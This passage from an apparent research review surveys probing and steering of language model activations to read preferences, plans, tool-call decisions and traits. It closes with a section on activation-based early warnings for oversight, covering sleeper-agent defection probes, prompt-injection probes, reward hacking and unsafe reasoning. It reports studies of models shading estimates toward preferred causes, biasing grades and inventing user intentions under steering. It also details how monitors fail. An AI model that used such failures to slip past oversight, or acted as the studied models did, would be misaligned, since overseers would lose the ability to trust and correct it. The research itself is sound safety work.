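In the invented cases below, y has a mean of 0, and a third outcome, z, has a mean of −2 and a variance of 0.5.

| | μx − μy | σx² and σy² | Chooses x over y | Chooses x over z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 2 | 0.5 each | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| Weak preference | 0.2 | 0.5 each | 57.9% | 98.6% |
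| Noisy preference | 2 | 50 each | 57.9% | 71.3% |

The weak and noisy cases look the same when the model chooses between x and y, but differ when it chooses between x and z. In the weak case the model almost always chooses x over z, so its choices are consistent and x and y are just close in value. In the noisy case its choices are erratic even when one option has a much lower mean.

The variance can reflect inconsistency of any kind, including a habit of choosing whichever option comes first. If a model always replied "A", pooling the two orders would make it appear indifferent between every pair. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found large position biases in several of the 20 models they tested and added a term for them to their own fit. The scale of the utilities is also arbitrary. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the probabilities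 unchanged, so a gap of 2 in one model isn't directly comparable with a gap of 2 in another.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more consistent choices. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. They also trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations for its description. The probes' accuracy at predicting choices rose with model size and approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. They chose which layer to report by its test accuracy, which tends to overstate the result, and some of the probes' accuracy could come from information about each outcome's topic.

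### Probes for chosen tasks and conflicting values

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested the topic explanation. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks to complete, fitted utilities for 6,000 tasks, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of each task prompt. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics missing from the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Probes on the output of a separate text encoder did worse for both models, so the wording of the tasks does not seem to explain the whole signal.

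The probe's readings also followed changes in preference. The researchers gave each model a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed one sentence, for example from a fascination with talks on AI to finding them painfully dull. When they compared the probe's scores under the two versions, the task matching the changed sentence ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. This is good evidence that the probe tracks the model's current preference. However, the probe's score does not show how easily that preference can be changed, and here changing one sentence could be enough.

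Steering had a large effect on Gemma. Adding the probe's direction over the words of one task and subtracting it over the words of the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%, depending on the sign. A random direction had no effect. The same methods had no comparable effect on Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there.

Values conflict more directly in the requests that Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, wrote for their study. One asks for help with removing a wasp nest, which sets helpfulness against avoiding harm, and an instruction tells the model which value should take priority. A second model scored from 0 to 100 how well each response preserved each value. Che and Wu predicted the difference between the two scores from a margin,

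m = (λi − λj)·Ah,

where h is the standardised activation, A projects it onto one or more directions that all the values share, and λi and λj describe how values i and j relate to those directions.

Che and Wu's probes predicted from the last token of the prompt whether a response would violate the stated priority, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88 in three sizes of Qwen2.5. A word-count classifier scored 0.68 to 0.70, and a rule that used only which value the instruction favoured scored 0.69 to 0.72. On requests with no stated priority, the probes scored 0.73 to 0.79, while the word-count classifier was close to chance. Che and Wu also steered Qwen2.5-7B along directions built without any labels for the pair of values in question. Reversing the steering changed the difference between the two scores by 42.8 points on average, compared with 3.2 for random directions.

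The activations therefore contain early information about which value the model will favor. However, Che and Wu left out responses with scores less than 15 points apart, where the model's preference may have been weakest. They also did not calibrate the margins across pairs of values, so a large margin for privacy over autonomy and a small one for honesty over helpfulness would not show that the model holds privacy more firmly than honesty.

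A direction that predicts a choice well may be a poor way to control it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines conflicting instructions in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with the direction that best separated the outcomes scored 0.156 on the study's measure of success and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with an average of four other probes scored 0.530.

### Character traits and persona vectors

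A character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, affects many choices at once. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for such traits. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes the procedure. For each trait, the researchers write some system prompts that encourage it and others that encourage its opposite, and the model answers the same 20 questions under both. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and clearly show the intended behaviour. The persona vector v is the difference-of-means direction between the two sets of answers, taken over the response tokens.

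Projecting an activation from the end of a prompt onto v gives a reading before the model responds. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared persona scores across system prompts that called for a trait at five levels. The scores rose with the level, although the relationship was weak for hallucination. This shows that the reading tracks instructions already visible in the prompt. A harder test would take prompts that call for the same level of a trait and use the reading to predict which ones lead to more of it in the responses.

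The procedure also has difficulty with traits that a model resists, because it needs examples of the model showing the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure could not extract some directions, but that a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model could recover one of them. Failure to extract a direction might therefore mean that the model resists the trait, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it.

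Persona vectors can also track changes during fine-tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) takes trait directions d from the original model and measures the drift at each checkpoint k as

drift = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·d / ‖h̄₀‖,

where h̄ₖ is the mean activation at that checkpoint and h̄₀ the mean before fine-tuning. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), this monitor separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, including on three kinds of data that its developers had not used to build it. But it detected significant drift at about the same point in training at which the model's responses became measurably misaligned. It therefore recognised the change without anticipating it by much.

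The reading may also depend on how the model is trained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes Drake and Eberstadt's work on a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, moved the activations towards a misaligned persona. Full fine-tuning on the same data did not, and the cosine between the movement and the persona direction changed sign. A monitor that tracked only this direction could miss the effects of full fine-tuning.

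A persona vector may also capture more than the trait it is named after. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) finds signs that some persona vectors are partly entangled with refusal. Similarly, Gilg's preference direction separated true statements from false ones, and steering along it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. That direction may represent something as broad as "good in this context".

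The context includes the role the model is playing. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the preference probe scored harmful responses above benign ones, much as the ethics direction reversed in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied. The text-encoder baseline did not reverse, so the probe was detecting more than the wording. On Qwen, the gap between benign and harmful scores narrowed but did not reverse. As with the truth probe, a strong reading may therefore reflect only the role.

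### Preferences that the question creates

A forced choice produces a preference even when the model has none. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared rating scales with and without a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o valued lives equally across countries when it could choose the midpoint, and ranked the countries when it could not. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the circumstances, and they did so on 48.2% to 100% of the stated-preference questions.

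A neutral answer could be a trained habit of avoiding controversy, so these results don't prove that the models were indifferent. A better check is whether forced choices generalise. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model prefers an outcome to an alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose the outcome at least as often after each improvement in only 41.3% of these series. With reasoning, it did so in 58.6%.

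The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure, but it is also lenient because a model that gives the same answer to all seven versions passes. Still, the results suggest that a utility function can fit a fixed list of outcomes well even if the values it describes don't extend to slightly different outcomes. A probe trained on the fitted utilities would have the same problem.

### Keeping a preference at a cost

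Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Judges who could not see the outcome preferred the entries written for high-utility outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility did not change this result. Entries written under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could write better entries and the judges could recognize them.

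Values do affect what models produce in other settings. In Betley, Treutlein and colleagues' *Value Leakage* (2026), a user asks for the most accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and adds that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards that side. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

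The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Zhou and Ackerman also found that models wrote worse entries when winning would fund a harmful cause, with a win rate of 40.5% against entries with no sponsor. Broad moral values may therefore influence behaviour even if the finer rankings from forced choices don't. In the donation task, the model's answer directly determined which cause received the money, so the model could get its preferred outcome without improving its work.

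The giraffe estimates come closer to showing that a model will sacrifice something for a preference, because the model gives up some of the accuracy the user asked for. Betley and colleagues also had coding agents grade texts labelled as the work of different models, and the labels biased the grades. An instruction to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. This is a small test of whether the bias resists pressure, with only one level of pressure.

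Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let Claude models explore four virtual rooms containing messages on different themes, including topics the models had said they liked. They then introduced costs and rewards. The models' stated preferences often matched their behaviour, but more so in some models and conditions than in others. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) set preferences against consequences such as shutdown or deletion and found no trade-off in many combinations of model and consequence. That result is ambiguous because a model that keeps its choice as the consequence becomes more severe may be firmly committed or may be ignoring the consequence.

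Direct evidence about commitment to values is therefore thin, and none of these studies used activations to predict how large a cost a model would accept. The missing experiment could start with the design that Wang and colleagues used, in which models have to perform the tasks they choose. Researchers would make the preferred task c times as long and fit

P(keeps its choice) = sigmoid(a − b·log₂ c).

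The model is equally likely to keep its choice or switch when log₂ c = a/b. For two preferences with a = 3, this happens when the task is 4 times as long if b = 1.5 and 64 times as long if b = 0.5. At the original length, the model makes each preferred choice 95% of the time, so the two preferences would have the same strength under the random-utility model.

A probe for commitment would have to distinguish these two preferences using activations recorded before either task is lengthened. Its baselines should include the fitted utilities and variances, the text of the tasks and the model's current role. The researchers should also lengthen both tasks equally in some trials, to check that the model responds to the difference in length rather than the mention of extra work. Finally, they could steer along the probe's direction. If it represents commitment, steering should change the length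 at which the model switches tasks but have little effect on its choice at the original length.

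## Plans and chosen actions

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a language model has a plan when an internal representation causes it to produce a particular later word or idea and also changes the preceding words so that the later one fits. For example, a model that is about to call someone an accountant has planned one word ahead if features for "accountant" are active before the word appears and make the model write "an" instead of "a". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The larger ones planned more, but even they seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

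A later output can be predictable even if the model has no plan for it. If a user asks for a list of fifty birds, a probe on the prompt's activations could predict a long reply simply because they encode the word "fifty". To tell a plan from information that merely allows a prediction, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the later output and the words leading up to it change too.

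### Forecasting the reply from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected the weaker kind of evidence in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They trained small neural-network probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six features of its reply. Two were the reply's length and its number of reasoning steps. Another two were which animal the model would introduce into a story and which option it would pick in a multiple-choice question after a short explanation. The last two were whether an answer would be right and whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would be correct. They call the first of these last two "answer confidence", but they labelled answers as right or wrong, so the probe predicts correctness.

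The probes predicted all six features better than chance in eight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and still did so on other datasets for the same tasks. They also predicted the length of a reply much better than the models did when asked to estimate it in tokens.

Cues in the prompt's text could account for some of the probes' success. For example, a maths problem that mentions many quantities tends to need more steps. Dong and colleagues compared the probes for choices and verdicts with random guessing, which doesn't show how much those probes relied on such cues. They also leave open whether the representations influence the reply.

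They also tracked two features, the animal and the correctness of the answer, through the reply. The probes' accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model first outlines its reply and then concentrates on local wording, and that the outcome becomes clearer as context accumulates. The dip may instead come from how the probes were trained. If they were trained only on activations from the prompt, as in the main experiment, they might misread the middle of a reply even if the information was still there.

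### Where rhyme plans reside

Rhyming couplets allow a causal test of planning, because the end of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known example in *What's the plan?*. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model's second line compared hunger to "a starving rabbit". When Lindsey's team suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too. But the evidence was a few examples from one closed model.

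Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered at a single token, using the difference-of-means direction between first lines with different rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight". Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

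To check whether the middle of the line suited the new rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the missing word. Without steering, every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. After steering, the models supplied the new rhyme at similar rates. Steering had therefore changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

In most of the models, however, steering worked only at the last word of the first line. It had a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

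In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) investigated this difference in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the line break. These probes did better than probes at the start of the second line, and the margin tended to grow with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. As a check, they trained similar probes on ordinary prose to predict the word eight tokens ahead, and these did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

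They then used patching to test whether the models relied on this information. For example, they took activations from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear", copied them into a run on the same line ending in "fright", and counted how often the couplet rhymed with "fear". The table gives the share of completions that switched when they patched every layer at one position.

| | Last word of the first line | Line break |
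|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the signal at the line break. The other three models encoded a plan-like signal there, but replacing it had almost no effect on the rhyme. Patching one layer at a time showed that in Gemma 3 27B the effect moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Copying only what five attention heads had carried from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% for copying the whole activation at the best layer. Copying from random sets of heads had no effect. These rates are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts (the interval for the 63% is 48% to 78%), but the rates for the other models were much lower.

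The high rates at the last word are weaker evidence of planning than they look. Replacing the early activations for "fright" with those for "fear" is much like changing the word in the prompt, and any model that can rhyme would then match the new word. Most of these models may keep using the first line's last word as they write, without storing a chosen rhyme at the line break. This fits the results of Maar and colleagues, because a model that works this way can still choose a phrase that leads up to the rhyme. But a monitor that read the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3 32B would be reading a signal that the model does not use.

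### Tool calls decoded before reasoning

An AI agent acts by calling tools, programs such as a search engine or a calendar. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a reasoning model has already chosen to call a tool when it starts writing its reasoning. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. When2Call tests whether a model correctly chooses to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. The other, drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes requests that the available tools can handle with requests that they can't.

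A linear probe on the activation just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning trace and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before and at the end of reasoning matched more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the reasoning changed the model's decision or the early probe misidentified the initial decision.

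Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by thinking. It could also result from reading one token at a time, as with the single-token probes Boppana and colleagues tried first. The decision might have been readable at other tokens during the dip.

Han and colleagues raised the objection that a probe may detect only the word about to appear. That objection is weak here because the next token starts the reasoning, not the tool call. Cues in the prompt are a bigger concern. Some prompts in When2Call list no tools, which makes a call impossible, and a classifier that saw only the text could learn this. Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report a text-only baseline.

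*Why2Speak* compares its probe with a text-only classifier and reaches a different result. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to speak in a group conversation. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the classifier's 0.631. After the model reasoned, the probe scored 0.976, but by then it could have picked up the conclusion from the reasoning trace. In a version trained to decide without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 at the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text-only classifier. The probing method could therefore find an early decision when training had produced one, but it found little sign of one in the model that reasoned first.

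Early decisions may be common for tool calls and rare for judgements about a conversation. The missing baseline could also explain some of the difference.

### Steering a tool call

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the early signal affects behaviour by steering activations along the difference-of-means direction between decisions to call a tool and decisions not to. They used 100 new examples for each condition. The table shows how many decisions flipped under the strongest steering.

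| | Steered away from a call | Steered towards a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar activation norm from an unrelated choice, between "true" and "false" in logic puzzles. This flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark, so the other flips did not come from disturbing the activations in general.

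One request in the study was "play baby Shark", but the only available tool, set_volume, adjusts the volume of audio playback. Before the model began reasoning, the probe estimated the probability of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasoned that set_volume cannot play a song, and its reply explained this and offered to adjust the volume. With the strongest steering towards a call, its reasoning again included that the user wanted music and that the tool only changed the volume, but it concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100 and made the call.

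Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the steered and unsteered responses and sort the changes into six categories. The two judges agreed on the category for 161 flips towards a tool call. The written reasoning usually rationalised these flips instead of arguing against them. In 108 of them, the steered response contained invented support, such as a missing detail or an intention the user never expressed. In another 48, as in the "baby Shark" case, the response mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it with a weak argument.

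Flips away from a call rarely involved invented support. Of the 88 on which the judges agreed, only 4 contained it, while 61 showed either prolonged hesitation or an argument that changed direction. The difference from flips towards a call may partly reflect the examples. The researchers steered towards a call only where the model had originally declined to make one, often because no tool fitted or a detail was missing. In such cases, the model can hardly justify a call without inventing something. The judges also knew which response had been steered and in which direction.

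These results show that the direction influences tool calls, but not that a decision made before reasoning determined the outcome. Steering continued throughout the reasoning and the final choice, so it could have acted at any stage. This may also explain why steering flipped Qwen3-4B more often when it reasoned (62% towards a call on When2Call) than when it didn't (29%), since a longer response gives steering more tokens to act on. Steering only at the last token of the prompt would be a better test of an early decision.

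In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered only at that position, though in models that named a tool without reasoning first. They averaged activations over two or three example requests for each tool and used the difference between two tools' averages to switch the model from one to the other. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this worked for 56% to 78% of pairs from a list of 15 tools.

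Wu and colleagues also tested tools that all concerned airline bookings, because a request about the weather differs from a request about shares in topic as well as tool. Steering still switched the chosen tool in 52% of pairs in one model and 44% in another. The method failed on near-synonyms such as send_email and send_message.

They also checked whether steering only raised the score of the tool's name. At the last layer, a direction designed to raise that score worked at least as well as the steering direction. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the steering direction switched more tool calls than the other direction did, so it apparently affected the choice of tool before the model converted that choice into a word.

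### Similar activations across an agent's runs

A single tool call is one choice, whereas an agent may make dozens, each depending on what it found earlier. Mehta and Datta looked for commitment in such sequences by running an agent ten times on the same question. The agent, based on Llama 3.1 70B, searched for evidence to answer 100 questions from HotpotQA. In each step it wrote a thought, took an action and received a result. At step s, Mehta and Datta recorded the activation hᵢ at the last token that run i had written and computed the average cosine similarity over all pairs of runs:

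Sim = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j.

Ten runs give 45 pairs, and a value near 1 means that the runs had reached nearly the same internal state.

Mehta and Datta compared the similarity of activations across runs with the stability of the agent's behaviour, measured by the coefficient of variation of the number of steps (the standard deviation divided by the mean). By this measure, behaviour is stable if runs take 12 and 13 steps, for example, and unstable if they take 5 and 25. Across the 94 questions with enough data, similarity at step 4 correlated with this variation at r = −0.35 and accounted for about 12% of the variance, so runs with similar activations tended to have similar lengths. They found this correlation by scanning 55 combinations of step and layer, but it remained significant after correction for the number of combinations.

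Much of the relationship arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar activations, since the model has read the same text, and also tend to behave alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in steps better than the activations did (r = −0.63). Once the analysis accounted for text similarity, the correlation for activations fell to 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

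The relationship also appeared only on the easy questions, which asked for yes-or-no comparisons. The correlation was −0.57 on those and −0.02 on the hard questions, which required the agent to combine several pieces of evidence. Two other models showed the same general pattern, with correlations of −0.65 and −0.36, and Llama's correlation was −0.83 on a different set of yes-or-no questions. These are the strongest correlations from the layers or steps examined, and shared text could contribute to them too.

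Similarity was high both on questions the agent usually got right and on questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer. The mean was 0.903 on the 62 questions it got right in at least 80% of runs, and 0.932 on the 21 questions it got right in at most 20% of runs but usually answered the same way. The difference was within the noise. Mehta and Datta call the second group "confidently wrong", although they measured agreement between runs, not the model's confidence.

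They then tried to create commitment by telling the agent at step 3 to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. For comparison, they inserted neutral text of the same length in some runs and nothing in others. Runs in all three conditions shared the same history up to that point, so the earlier evidence did not differ between them.

| | Similarity at step 4 | Variation in number of steps | Accuracy |
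|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with neutral text. Compared with the standard agent, the reduction was only 15% and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and accuracy did not improve. The neutral text made activations considerably more similar across runs, since every run had read the same extra words, but the agent's behaviour became no more stable. Similar activations can therefore occur without any sign of commitment in behaviour.

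Mehta and Datta reserve "premature commitment" for cases in which early settling prevents a useful revision. They did not observe any such case directly. Doing so would require giving the agent a document that contradicts its current answer and recording whether it changes that answer. Repeating this at successive steps would show when the agent stops revising, and whether similarity had risen beforehand.

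### Deciding early, firmly and well

In the "baby Shark" case, the low probability of a tool call before reasoning suggests that Qwen3-4B had already decided not to call the tool. This was a good decision, because the only tool could not play music, but it was not firm enough to withstand the strongest push.

A decision that is easy to predict can still be easy to overturn, as Cox and colleagues found with answers. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.9992, and without steering, Qwen3-4B made the call after a few sentences. When steered away from the call, it generated reasoning about whether the city name needed a state and ended by asking the user for more information. In another example, where the user requested the weather in Quintana Roo, steering made the model's trace much longer, but the model still made the same call.

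The figures from Esakkiraja and colleagues give a better hint of firmness than these single cases. In all eight comparisons, decisions that steering flipped had longer reasoning traces before steering, on average, than decisions it did not flip. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the calls that steering prevented had averaged 537 tokens of reasoning, and the calls it did not prevent had averaged 208. Decisions that the model reached quickly may therefore be harder to overturn. However, difficult requests could cause both the long traces and the flips, and the study did not test whether the early probe could predict which decisions steering would fail to flip.

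One could measure firmness more directly by pushing the activation harder until the decision changes. Wu and colleagues did this for four pairs of tools. The activation moved smoothly from one tool's average towards the other's, but the model's call switched at a single point, which depended on the pair and the model. A decision that switches under a weak push is less firm, in this narrow sense, than one that needs a strong push. It is unknown whether a user's objection would also change the less firm decision more easily.

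Researchers need a standard outside a model's activations to judge whether it decides well. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a tool as necessary for a given model if that model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By this strict standard, four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made the wrong choice about using a calculator on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B's mistakes were mostly unnecessary calls, while Llama 3.2 3B more often failed to call the calculator when it needed to.

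Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles in the late layers, just before the model responded. In most mismatches between need and action, the first probe had correctly identified whether the tool was needed, but the model acted otherwise. They describe this as a gap between knowing and doing. That may overstate what the models know, because a probe trained on past failures could be detecting difficult sums without the model treating them as a reason to use a calculator. Even so, a probe that accurately predicts a call may reveal little about whether the call is needed.

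Committing to a plan early can be reasonable. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared agents that made long plans based on guesses about what they had not yet seen with agents that planned only for what they had observed. The two strategies reached similar accuracy across three models. The cautious agents had fewer failed attempts but made more calls to the model, so whether an agent has committed too soon depends partly on how serious a failed attempt is.

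## Use as an early warning in oversight

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's servers is about to delete the only backup. A warning is useful only if it comes before the deletion and leaves time to stop it. The argument for taking such warnings from activations has five premises:

1. The activations represent the state that leads to the harmful act.
2. A probe can read that state before the act.
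3. The reading adds to what a monitor could learn from the text.
4. The probe still works in settings that differ from its training data.
5. The alarm leaves enough time for a useful response.

The warning system fails if any of these is false, and a high AUROC on one test set leaves most of them open.

### What sets off the alarm

Some of the clearest evidence that a model can represent a coming harmful act comes from sleeper agents, which researchers train to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to pursue a hidden, dangerous goal. Anthropic built "defection probes" to predict when such models would switch. It trained the probes on generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, and included nothing about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probes still reached AUROCs above 0.99, so these models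 evidently represented the difference between their two modes. But researchers had trained a sharp switch into them, and a model that becomes harmful in some other way may have no similar switch for a probe to detect.

A probe can also get a near-perfect score by detecting the wrong signal. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* examines a computer-operating agent that faces prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A linear probe distinguished screens with a malicious banner from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.998. However, a banner of scrambled, meaningless text could produce the same score, and a direct comparison did not reliably separate malicious banners from harmless lookalikes. For attacks hidden in a page's text, four simple numbers describing the input were enough to match a near-perfect probe. The labels recorded only whether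 an injection was present, so the probe could score well without detecting malice. The activations may still contain information about what a banner says, but the 0.998 AUROC is not evidence that they do.

Even a valid reading may not show when an agent will act. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studies reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how a task measures success. A high reward-hacking score from the activations indicated a general tendency, but not necessarily that the agent was about to exploit anything. Predictions of the next step improved when the monitor also used the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities and features of the situation. In the server example, a probe might correctly detect that the agent is inclined to take shortcuts for hours before one becomes available, and an alarm that sounds that whole time wouldn't help anyone decide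 when to step in.

### Warnings with a known error rate

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using its activations at the last token of the prompt, to predict behaviour that appears only later in the reply, such as a refusal or a broken output format. To decide when to trust a probe, they drew on conformal prediction, a method that gives predictions a known error rate.

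Suppose the probe estimates whether a model will refuse a request or comply. Conformal prediction then works as follows:

1. The researcher takes n prompts that were not in the probe's training data and records what the model does with each. Each prompt gets a calibration score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the behaviour that followed. A high score means that the probe was badly wrong.
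2. The researcher chooses a tolerable error rate ε and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 prompts and ε = 0.1, it is the 90th lowest score.
3. For a new prompt, the system computes 1 − p for each possible behaviour and keeps those that score no higher than q. If it keeps only "refuse", it predicts a refusal. If it keeps both behaviours or neither, it makes no prediction.

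The method guarantees that

P(the actual behaviour is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε.

This holds because, if the new prompt comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning the prompts would be just as probable in any other order. If a company calibrates its system on short questions and attackers then send long, disguised ones, most of the new scores may exceed q, and the 90% probability no longer holds. Successive steps of one agent's run can also break the condition, because each step depends on those before it.

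The guarantee also allows a higher error rate among the warnings an overseer receives than across all prompts, because the system cannot be wrong when it keeps both behaviours. Suppose it keeps both for 60 of 100 prompts and a single behaviour for the other 40. Ten of those 40 predictions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee, in which case only 75% of the warnings would be right.

In their experiments, Ashok and May instead targeted the accuracy of the predictions themselves, choosing the lowest confidence cutoff at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on a validation set were right. The guarantee above does not cover this rule, because a cutoff chosen for its results on one dataset may have done well there partly by luck. For one behaviour, breaking a required JSON format, accuracy on new prompts was as low as 84%.

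The share of prompts on which the probe was confident enough to make a prediction varied widely:

| Behaviour | Prompts with a prediction |
|---|---|
| Refusing or answering a possibly harmful request | 83% |
| Declining or answering a possibly unanswerable question | 15% and 44% on two datasets |
| Following or breaking a JSON format | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third |
| Giving a high- or low-confidence answer | About 4% |

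The system usually made no prediction for the harder behaviours, and an overseer should not be reassured by the lack of one. The probes were also somewhat less accurate on longer outputs, and they could not give usable warnings of wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Correctness probes elsewhere have done better than chance, but being right 90% of the time is much harder.

Ashok and May also used the probes' predictions to skip a model's written reasoning on 27 sets of classification questions, which cut computation by an average of 65% without lowering average accuracy. When they trained and calibrated a probe on other datasets for the same kind of task, it cut computation by 81%, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points. The two averages cover different groups of datasets, but setting a probe's threshold on unfamiliar data could well make it overconfident in this way.

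### Unsafe answers predicted from unfinished reasoning

A reasoning trace gives a monitor more to read, and it takes the model time to write. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models. Training these models to reason about maths and science had weakened their tendency to refuse. Their traces could be misleading. In one trace, a model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not help, but then answered anyway.

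Chan and colleagues used forced answering after every sentence of each trace and had an automated evaluator judge each answer safe or unsafe. They then trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of a sentence to predict the verdict. Their main measure was

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the monitor's positive predictions that are right and R is the share of positive cases that it finds. They multiplied it by 100 and counted safe answers, usually the minority, as the positive cases.

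For one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 69.1 on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, while the best text monitor, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 52.1. The gap was smaller on another set, HarmBench, at 73.7 to 65.0. The probe also outperformed GPT-4.1 and seven computer science students in a test on 60 examples.

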